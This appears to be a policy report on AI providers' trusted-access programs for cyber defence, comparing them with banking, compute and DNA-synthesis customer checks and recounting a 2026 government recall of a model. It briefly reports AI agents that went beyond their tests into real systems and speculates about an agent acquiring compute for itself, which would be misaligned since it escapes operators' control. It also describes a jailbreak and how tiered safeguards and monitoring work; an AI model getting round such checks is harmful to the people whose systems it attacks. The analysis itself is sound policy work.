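The researchers would choose defenders by how much depends on them and by how well they could use and protect the model. A company that makes an operating system is an easy choice. A town's water company is harder, because the town depends on it but it may have nobody who could run the model, and its passwords might be easy to steal. The researchers would protect it mainly through its software suppliers and security contractors, which works only if those firms do the work. In Lawfare, they complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

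### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, and a few organisations got more permissive models. By April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

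In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", so it wants to base access on objective criteria that software can increasingly check. This helps small firms with no contacts at OpenAI. But the facts that software can check most easily, such as whether a passport is genuine, reveal little about what a user intends to do.

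According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals applying for this access show a government ID and pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks through the identity company Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the security of the applicant's device. Organisations describe themselves and their intended use on a form.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates the levels of access with the example of a defender who might want a working demonstration of a published flaw to check that a fix stops it.

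| Model and access | Write the demonstration | Use it on a live website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, any customer | Refused | – |
| GPT-5.5, verified defender | Done | Refused |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, selected defenders | Done | Built the tool and tried it on a practice server |

The request in the last column named a website but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. A model usually can't confirm permission from a conversation. At the highest access level, OpenAI therefore relies more on choosing the right customers, and it adds stronger verification and closer monitoring. Verified defenders using the ordinary GPT-5.5 still cannot get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

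OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. Later models also gave program members more capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model developed working attacks for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software.

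Few people can use GPT-6 Cyber. In August OpenAI had split its expanded program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. The model went first to a select group within the Red tier, with the rest of that tier to follow. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that the leading AI companies' models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

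An approved account is worth stealing, so since September 1 individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which is stored on a physical device and is much harder to steal than a password. Members who don't set one up go back to standard access.

The rest of the protection is contractual. OpenAI's *Request trusted access for cyber*, the application form for organisations, says a customer may give access only to its own staff who need it and must report any suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone misuses the access in breach of the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's liability, without the usual contractual limits on what the customer owes. This gives a bank a strong reason to comply, but it would not deter a criminal who set up a company with no assets.

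OpenAI has a separate version for government work, with narrower terms. Approved agencies and their contractors may use it only for defence, not for government hacking operations.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. They also had to be important. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

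That is a reasonable way to choose the first 200 members, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing directly reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Another criticism, from the policy institute IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, is that AI companies choose partners without a full view of the threats because they lack the intelligence that governments have.

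Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer refusals on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 it combined the two as the Cyber Verification Program. Members of every tier can now use Mythos, and the tiers differ in what the safeguards allow. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
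|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with a team whose core work is testing by attack | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or payments between banks |
| What it unlocks | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
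| People allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Glasswing's existing partners moved into Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

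In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that take services offline and anything that causes physical damage. The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so if a hospital's security team gets approval, the hospital's vaccine researchers still face the same biology classifiers.

Anthropic tested whether the tiers really differ, using simulated attacks with several stages. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, gives the results:

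| Access | Attempts blocked | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General customers | All, at the first prompt | None |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | Not given |
| Red Team Access | None of 50 | 34 of 50 |

Defense Access evidently comes with real restrictions, although four unblocked attempts in 50 is consistent with a true rate of unblocked attempts anywhere from about 2% to 19%. With Red Team Access, the model did as well as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic says it still blocks the most harmful actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware. But the classifiers would probably do little to stop a dishonest member from carrying out an ordinary break-in, so the decision to admit someone matters far more than it does for Defense Access.

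### A small security firm applies

Imagine an eight-person firm that local hospitals and shops pay to try to break into their systems. The firm has a standard Team subscription to Claude. Claude reviews a client's code without trouble, but stops when the testers ask it to show that a flaw can be exploited.

Team subscribers can get only Defense Access, so the owner first has to move the firm to an Enterprise plan or a developer account. She then applies once for everyone. She gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows her government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also describes what the team does and how it will use Claude.

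For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the firm really is in this business. One item is enough if it is strong, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. The firm has neither, so it has to take the route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
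- at least two testers with professional certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The owner must also attest that the firm checks its employees' backgrounds, controls the devices they work on, restricts outgoing network traffic and uses logins that resist phishing. A large company will already have these measures in place, but for a firm of eight people, adding them could easily be the most expensive part of the application.

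The firm qualifies for Defense Access, so it gets that access while Anthropic considers the rest of its request, and its testers can start confirming flaws within days. Red Team approval takes at least a couple of weeks more. An administrator then has to create a separate workspace for the program and add only people on the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

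The firm does only client work, and it still can't use any of this for clients because approval covers only an organisation's own systems by default. To serve clients, the owner has to register a "managed service", in which her staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This takes about another week and requires a company officer's sign-off. Anthropic can remove the firm from the program if it serves clients without this approval.

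An honest firm with complete paperwork waits about three weeks if Anthropic meets its targets. If Anthropic turns it down, it can apply again after seven days. A firm founded six months ago that has no accreditation and hasn't been credited with finding a flaw would have to wait until it is a year old. A freelance tester can get only Defense Access, regardless of skill.

These requirements would put off most casual criminals, who are unlikely to have a year-old business and two certified colleagues, but a patient group could meet the requirements. Credit for finding one flaw replaces most of the evidence about the business, and someone planning an attack can also find and report a real flaw. Anthropic also takes the applicant's word for some of the security measures, such as background checks. Its systems enforce others, for example by requiring Red Team members to switch off API keys, the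 long passwords that software uses to reach the model. Defense Access members may keep theirs until December 15 if each key expires within seven days. Someone who stole a key could do a lot in seven days, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

### Limits on people, but not on agents

Neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's terms set a maximum number of agents. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 are on the number of people. An organisation could, within the rules, have 2,500 agents working with the fewest restrictions Anthropic offers if 25 approved people each ran 100. OpenAI approves organisations, user accounts and API keys, and makes the customer responsible for everything done through them, whether by a person or an agent.

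Cost is a looser limit on access and would not stop a well-funded group. Subscribers to Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together, and then have to buy credits or use another model. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* lists OpenAI's price as $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra.

The companies, then, mostly restrict what the model will do and who may ask. A uniform cap on the number of agents would slow large defenders as well as attackers. But Anthropic and OpenAI already ask applicants to describe their work, so they could set each member's limit to fit that work and raise it on request. A stolen account at the eight-person firm would then be of little use for attacking 1,200 websites, even before anyone noticed the theft.

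Without such a limit, Anthropic and OpenAI have to notice the attack. Anthropic requires members to let it keep records of their use, though some organisations are exempt. OpenAI warns that it may restrict access to its permissive models for customers whose records it doesn't keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it sees less of what they do. A sudden jump from one target to hundreds should be easy to see in the records. An approved tester who attacks one extra company would be much harder to spot, because each request would look like approved work.

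OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This should help prevent accidents like those of 2026, when AI companies' agents went beyond their tests and into real systems. It doesn't help when a user sets a scope without having the right to do so.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. By October, more than 33,000 flaws found under Anthropic's efforts had been rated critical or high. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of them, so Anthropic considers it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That may be right, but partners with impressive results may also have been more likely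 to answer the survey, in which case the others would add less than Anthropic expects.

It is much harder to say how many of these flaws anyone has fixed. Todd reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched. The best public record covers something else, the free software that Anthropic scans itself, where the people who maintain the code are often volunteers. Anthropic publishes the running totals, and these are the figures for November 2:

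| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Critics usually cite a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure", noting that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every fix that a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic's report.

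VulnCheck's comparison is also unfair because it counts flaws that maintainers hadn't heard about and so couldn't fix. It sets 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%, but Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of them. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of those 5,087. Many of the reports were also recent, as the number of entries in the ledger had more than doubled since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its tone.

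Even 12% is a poor result for a program meant to use a head start. Three days after this count, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with the hardware could download a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. As far as Anthropic knew, about 4,450 of the flaws it had reported were still open at that point.

Some of the 4,450 won't be real flaws. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Most of the reports that maintainers received (3,225) had no outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports when VulnCheck wrote. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. One project is a small sample, and curl's code may already be unusually well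 checked. Still, each false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search and checks every flaw before reporting it. He has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He may have chosen responsive projects, but the contrast suggests that the shortage is of people to check and fix flaws, rather than of models to find them. Anthropic agrees that human review is the slowest step. In October it nevertheless began offering a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*), which leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in credits for using Claude. Claude can draft a patch, but a person still has to take responsibility for releasing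 it.

Organisations with their own security staff are probably better at repairing flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. Many Glasswing partners are large companies in a similar position. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own product, Cornelißen notes, the fix never appears in Anthropic's public record. The partners' true repair rate, which only they know, could therefore be far above 12%.

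### Judging the programs

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos deserves the credit. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. In government tests, Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 at developing attacks from known flaws, so his claim would not hold for hacking in general. But finding flaws is a different skill, and a partner that assigns a good team to its oldest code will find flaws with almost any strong model.

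OpenAI's results give some support to this doubt. By April, Codex Security, a scanning product in research preview, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. It did so without GPT-5.4-Cyber, the restricted model that OpenAI introduced the same day it gave the figure. The total is several times the number of fixes in Anthropic's public record, though the two companies count differently and "contributed to" is vague. But defenders can clearly fix a lot of software without a restricted model.

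VulnCheck has linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers have used two of them. Like the exploitation rate for all flaws, this doesn't show whether defenders fixed the rest in time or attackers never wanted them.

The companies reveal less about whom they turn away. Anthropic has acknowledged that it will sometimes decline eligible applicants by mistake. Even a low error rate could exclude many defenders, because nearly all applicants are presumably honest. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, ten of them malicious, and that the check catches nine of the ten but also rejects 2% of the honest applicants. The company would refuse about 209 applicants, of whom about 200 would be defenders. The number of refusals alone would make such a program look effective, even though most of the people it refused were those it was meant to help. The one malicious applicant who got through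 would face few technical obstacles if given Red Team Access.

A proper test would compare members with similar organisations that were not members. The June group of Glasswing partners went without Mythos Preview for two months longer than the April group, but comparing the two could mislead. Anthropic chose the earliest partners for their importance, so they probably had better security teams from the start. The queue for Red Team Access could provide a fairer comparison. Anthropic can't review everyone at once, so it could take applicants who meet the basic requirements in random order. After a few months, it could ask those who got in early and those still waiting how many serious flaws they had fixed and what they had used to find them.

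## Identity checks in banking, cloud computing and DNA synthesis

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs are less than a year old, too new to show whether checking identities reduces crime. Banks have checked their customers for decades. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks help investigators build cases, but researchers have found little evidence that they reduce crime. The checks also cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and leave some honest people without banking services.

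### What a bank checks

When a small furniture importer opens an account at an American bank, the bank verifies the company's identity and finds out who really owns or controls it (its "beneficial owners"). It then rates the risk that the company will launder money, or disguise criminal earnings as legitimate income. If the risk looks high, perhaps because nobody can explain where the owner's money came from, the bank investigates further before accepting the company.

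Banks keep checking customers after an account opens. If a business that sells a few sofas a week starts moving millions of dollars between foreign accounts, the bank has to send a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The report isn't proof of a crime, but investigators can compare it with information from other banks.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses banks' know-your-customer duties as a model for AI. It also describes how, from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks followed them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which is known as structuring.

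Banks also have a reason not to check customers too closely, since launderers can be profitable. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), regulators have fined virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe for violations, and the fines have not hurt the banks' share prices. An AI provider would face a similar conflict of interest, because a customer who runs a thousand agents around the clock brings in a lot of revenue.

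### How much criminal money the checks catch

The best-known estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities recover about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

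Other estimates are higher but still small. UN News (2011) reported that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of illicit money worldwide, and OCCRP's *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP* gives the UN figure as about 0.2%. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* found that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of estimated criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. More recently, Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reported that European ministers were still trying to raise the rate.

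Pol admits that the data are poor, and *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* finds no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, globally or in any country. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but $3 billion is probably still a small share of the total. For it to be 10%, criminals would have to earn only $30 billion a year, a hundredth of the figure Pol used.

A better objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure because it leaves out the costs that checks impose on criminals. The blog Moneyness (2023) points out that Dutch drug traffickers have to pay criminal brokers to handle their banknotes, which works like a tax even if police seize no cash. Without this cost, cocaine might be about 15% cheaper if traffickers passed on all the savings. By the same reasoning, an identity check that makes an attacker set up a fake company does some good even if the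 attacker eventually gets an account.

Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, tested what happens when countries tighten their controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards for these controls, evaluates each country about once a decade, on a schedule set well in advance. Countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years after an evaluation report. The researchers could therefore compare countries that had just been evaluated with countries still awaiting evaluation.

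Detection of money laundering rose by 31% in the evaluated countries, but Fracassi and colleagues found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over four years. This doesn't prove the controls had no effect on these crimes, because crime data are noisy, four years may be too short, and better policing can increase the number of recorded crimes while the true number falls.

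The most thorough recent review, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. It did find that the system helps the police pursue criminal enterprises. Reports from banks and casinos add details to existing investigations and corroborate other evidence.

Part of the problem may be weak follow-up after a bank files its report. Countries score an average of 20% for how effectively they investigate and punish money laundering, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). If AI providers had to report suspicious customers to an agency without the staff to follow up, the reports would probably achieve little.

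### Who pays and who loses service

Fracassi and colleagues cite direct costs of $200–400 billion a year. They found that trade between countries fell by about 4% after an evaluation, although foreign investment rose by 8%. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small institutions and poor countries most. An earlier study they cite found that strict American rules shifted lending from smaller banks to larger ones. Expensive KYC rules for AI could similarly favour the biggest providers and worsen the concentration that critics of restricted access fear.

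Some honest customers lose service altogether. Banks often cut ties with whole countries rather than assess each client there. South Sudan, for example, has struggled to get international finance because it cannot meet the international standards. AI providers could easily do the same, since rejecting every applicant from a poor country costs them little and saves a lot of checking.

In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe a trilemma between effective controls, civil liberties and financial inclusion. A bank can catch more criminals by demanding more information from everyone, which reduces privacy, or by rejecting anyone who seems risky, which excludes more people. They still see room to improve the present system. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks by how well they prevent illicit finance rather than by technical compliance. Under the proposal, once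 a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures.

### Checking who rents computing power

Egan and Heim would require companies that rent out AI chips to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The full checks would cover only customers whose total use reaches a threshold, initially about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have reached the threshold in 2023.

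A provider would count each customer's chip-hours, which it already does for billing, and could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before reaching the threshold, customers would have to identify their company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and describe what they wanted the chips for, or the provider would cut them off. The provider would not need to read customers' code or data.

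The provider would keep most of these records itself. It would tell the US Commerce Department about customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those under American trade restrictions, with unclear funding or with strong ties to a country of concern. Providers would also share information to catch anyone who split a large project between them. One technique for this, private set intersection, lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

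In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that was broader in some ways. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers in general, not only those training large models. Cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A company could have avoided the identity checks by showing that it had a good program for deterring abuse.

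Requiring identity checks would have been a big change for cloud companies, which typically asked new customers for little more than an email address and a way to pay. Some commenters on an earlier version of the proposal thought malicious users knew how to avoid the checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, said know-your-customer (KYC) checks were costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale.

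The proposal had still not become law in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. It rested on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one behind the AI-training reports, according to a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026). The same notice still lists the order behind the identity checks, so the Commerce Department could presumably revive that part.

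Congress has been working on a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' use of advanced chips over the internet, as it already restricts exports of the chips themselves. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A cloud company could hardly obey such restrictions without knowing who its customers are, although the bill is not itself a KYC law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

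### Why a training threshold misses agents

Training a large model takes far more computing power than most uses of it. The operator who attacked 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 spent about $5,000, one ten-thousandth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. This operator would fall far below a threshold designed to catch the developer of a new GPT-4.

Even an enormous group of agents could stay below it. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to run a model is:

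operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing that many tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 2.6 × 10²² operations. That is 0.13% of the operations used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at around 2 × 10²⁵. If the agents also read ten times as much text as they wrote, the total would still be under 2%.

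Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would catch that group of agents, but also many ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim expect developers to fall into two clear groups, those who train frontier models and those who use far less computing power, which makes a threshold for training easy to set. Computing power does not separate harmful agents from harmless ones as clearly, since a shop's customer-service agents may use more of it than a criminal's hacking agents. Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover running models, though they suggest that governments might regulate it later.

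Someone who uses a hosted model doesn't rent chips. If an attacker runs agents on Claude, the cloud company's customer is Anthropic, which would pass any identity check. KYC for computing power is therefore most relevant to people who rent chips to run an open-weights model, because no AI provider can check them.

A computing threshold can miss dangerous models too. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) examines AI models that help design proteins and other biological molecules. One popular model, RoseTTAFold, was trained on eight chips in four weeks for about $10,000. A 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, but it was still about 270 times the computing used to train RoseTTAFold.

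### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check both the customer and the product. When a scientist orders a genetic sequence, software compares it with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist checks who the scientist is, where they work and why they need the sequence. The company might fill the order for a vaccine laboratory but would refuse someone who can't explain the request. It can take days to decide because it hasn't shipped anything yet.

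Moulange and colleagues counted customer checks and DNA screening among the seven most promising of 25 measures against misuse of biological design tools. They noted that making screening compulsory would require government regulation. Many companies already screen voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has its members check both orders and customers, and has estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

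The United States first tried to extend screening through research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Funding conditions and voluntary schemes don't bind a company that sells only to private customers and hasn't joined a scheme. A scheme that covers 80% of capacity won't necessarily catch 80% of dangerous orders, because there is no reason to expect those orders to be spread evenly among sellers.

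### What carries over to agents

A DNA synthesis company can screen a whole order before delivering anything, but AI providers mostly lack this advantage because an agent does its work after the user has access. A request to check a network for weaknesses may look harmless, and the provider can tell whose network it is only from the agent's later actions.

| Service | What the seller can inspect | When | How the seller can stop misuse |
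|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | The whole sequence | Before delivery | Refuse the order |
| Bank account | Each payment | As long as the account is open | Block payments or close the account |
| Rented chips | Type of chips and hours of use | During the rental | End the rental |
| Hosted agents | Requests and actions | While the agents work | Stop the agents or suspend the account |

Hosted agents are therefore more like a bank account than a DNA order. The initial identity check matters, but much of the protection has to come from watching whether later activity fits the customer's stated purpose. This is harder for an agent provider than for a bank. A bank may have weeks to spot a pattern of laundering, but an agent can break into a network in less than a day, so the provider would need automatic monitoring that can pause the agents.

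Providers could review some agent work the way DNA synthesis companies review orders, before the customer receives anything. Claude Security, for example, delivers finished results, which Anthropic could inspect first. A provider could also ask for a plan before letting one user launch a thousand agents, and require a new plan if the job changed. Requiring plans would add little delay for a company that audits its own software once a month, but it would be a nuisance for researchers who don't know in advance what their agents will need to do.

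Banks' checks on beneficial owners could also be useful, because one person may control many companies, just as one operator can control many accounts and agents. However, American banks and regulators have struggled for years with companies that hide their real owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule that took effect in January 2024, requiring companies to report their owners, would help, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

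A cloud customer could be an AI agent trying to get computing power for itself, a possibility that banks have rarely had to consider. An identity check could at least require a person or company to take responsibility for the account.

### Weighing the costs to honest users

The banking evidence suggests that KYC would be more useful for investigating attacks than for preventing them. If a provider knows who paid for an account, the police have a lead, and an attacker who expects this may be less willing to try. Both benefits are weaker against operators who use false documents or stolen accounts, and against those in countries that will not prosecute them, such as state-backed hackers.

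Identity checks also create records that criminals may want to steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through one of its contractors. The danger is greater if an AI provider keeps these documents with records of what each person asked. The provider could reduce the risk by having a separate company check the documents and keeping only the result, but that company then becomes a target.

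Identity checks shut out people without identity documents, even if nothing is stolen. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them are unlikely to run groups of agents soon, but the checks also exclude people whose documents foreign companies won't accept and people with good reasons not to show theirs.

The breach model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the open service checked all 100 million of its users and 1% of the honest ones could not pass, it would exclude about a million people. If the check also stopped half of the 1,000 malicious users, it would prevent about 2,400 of the 4,800 expected breaches, or 1,200 if the blocked attackers used the free model instead. The service would turn away at least 400 honest people for each breach it prevented.

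If the provider checked only the 5,000 people who wanted the system without safeguards, the same 1% failure rate would exclude about 50 people, who could still use the ordinary version. A provider could also check the identity of anyone who asks to run very large numbers of agents, and let everyone else run a few without a check.

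## Government control over who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use particular AI models. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off two new models, which led the company to withdraw both from everyone, and it asked OpenAI to offer one of its own to only about 20 customers. These events show that a government can shut down a hosted model in an evening. But such control was narrow, because the American measures did not cover open weights and nobody tried to limit how many agents a customer could run.

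### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework would then work like this:

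1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Company access programs tend to miss these defenders.

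The executive order rules out any mandatory licence. The law firm WilmerHale points out in its summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, that the government gets no veto and developers still choose their release dates. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts.

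According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, a draft in May asked for 90 days of government access before release. If owners fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, as in the earlier table of delays, they would fix 10% during a 30-day head start and 27% during a 90-day one. However, only the government has the model during this time, so private owners benefit only if officials pass on what they find, perhaps through the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order also created.

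### The Fable 5 recall

Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration used a compulsory one.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
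| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 starts to return worldwide |

Some accounts wrongly date the return to June 18.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The directive required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off.

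The government acted because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave two further reasons. Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and the administration wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened the government's own security, which might take a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Citing anonymous sources, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group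 linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that applying this standard for recalling a model to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

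So this jailbreak added almost no risk. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government could reply that a bypass found within three days made a worse one likely, and that only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the abilities of Mythos. The public evidence still favours Anthropic on the size of the threat, although officials may have had intelligence they did not share.

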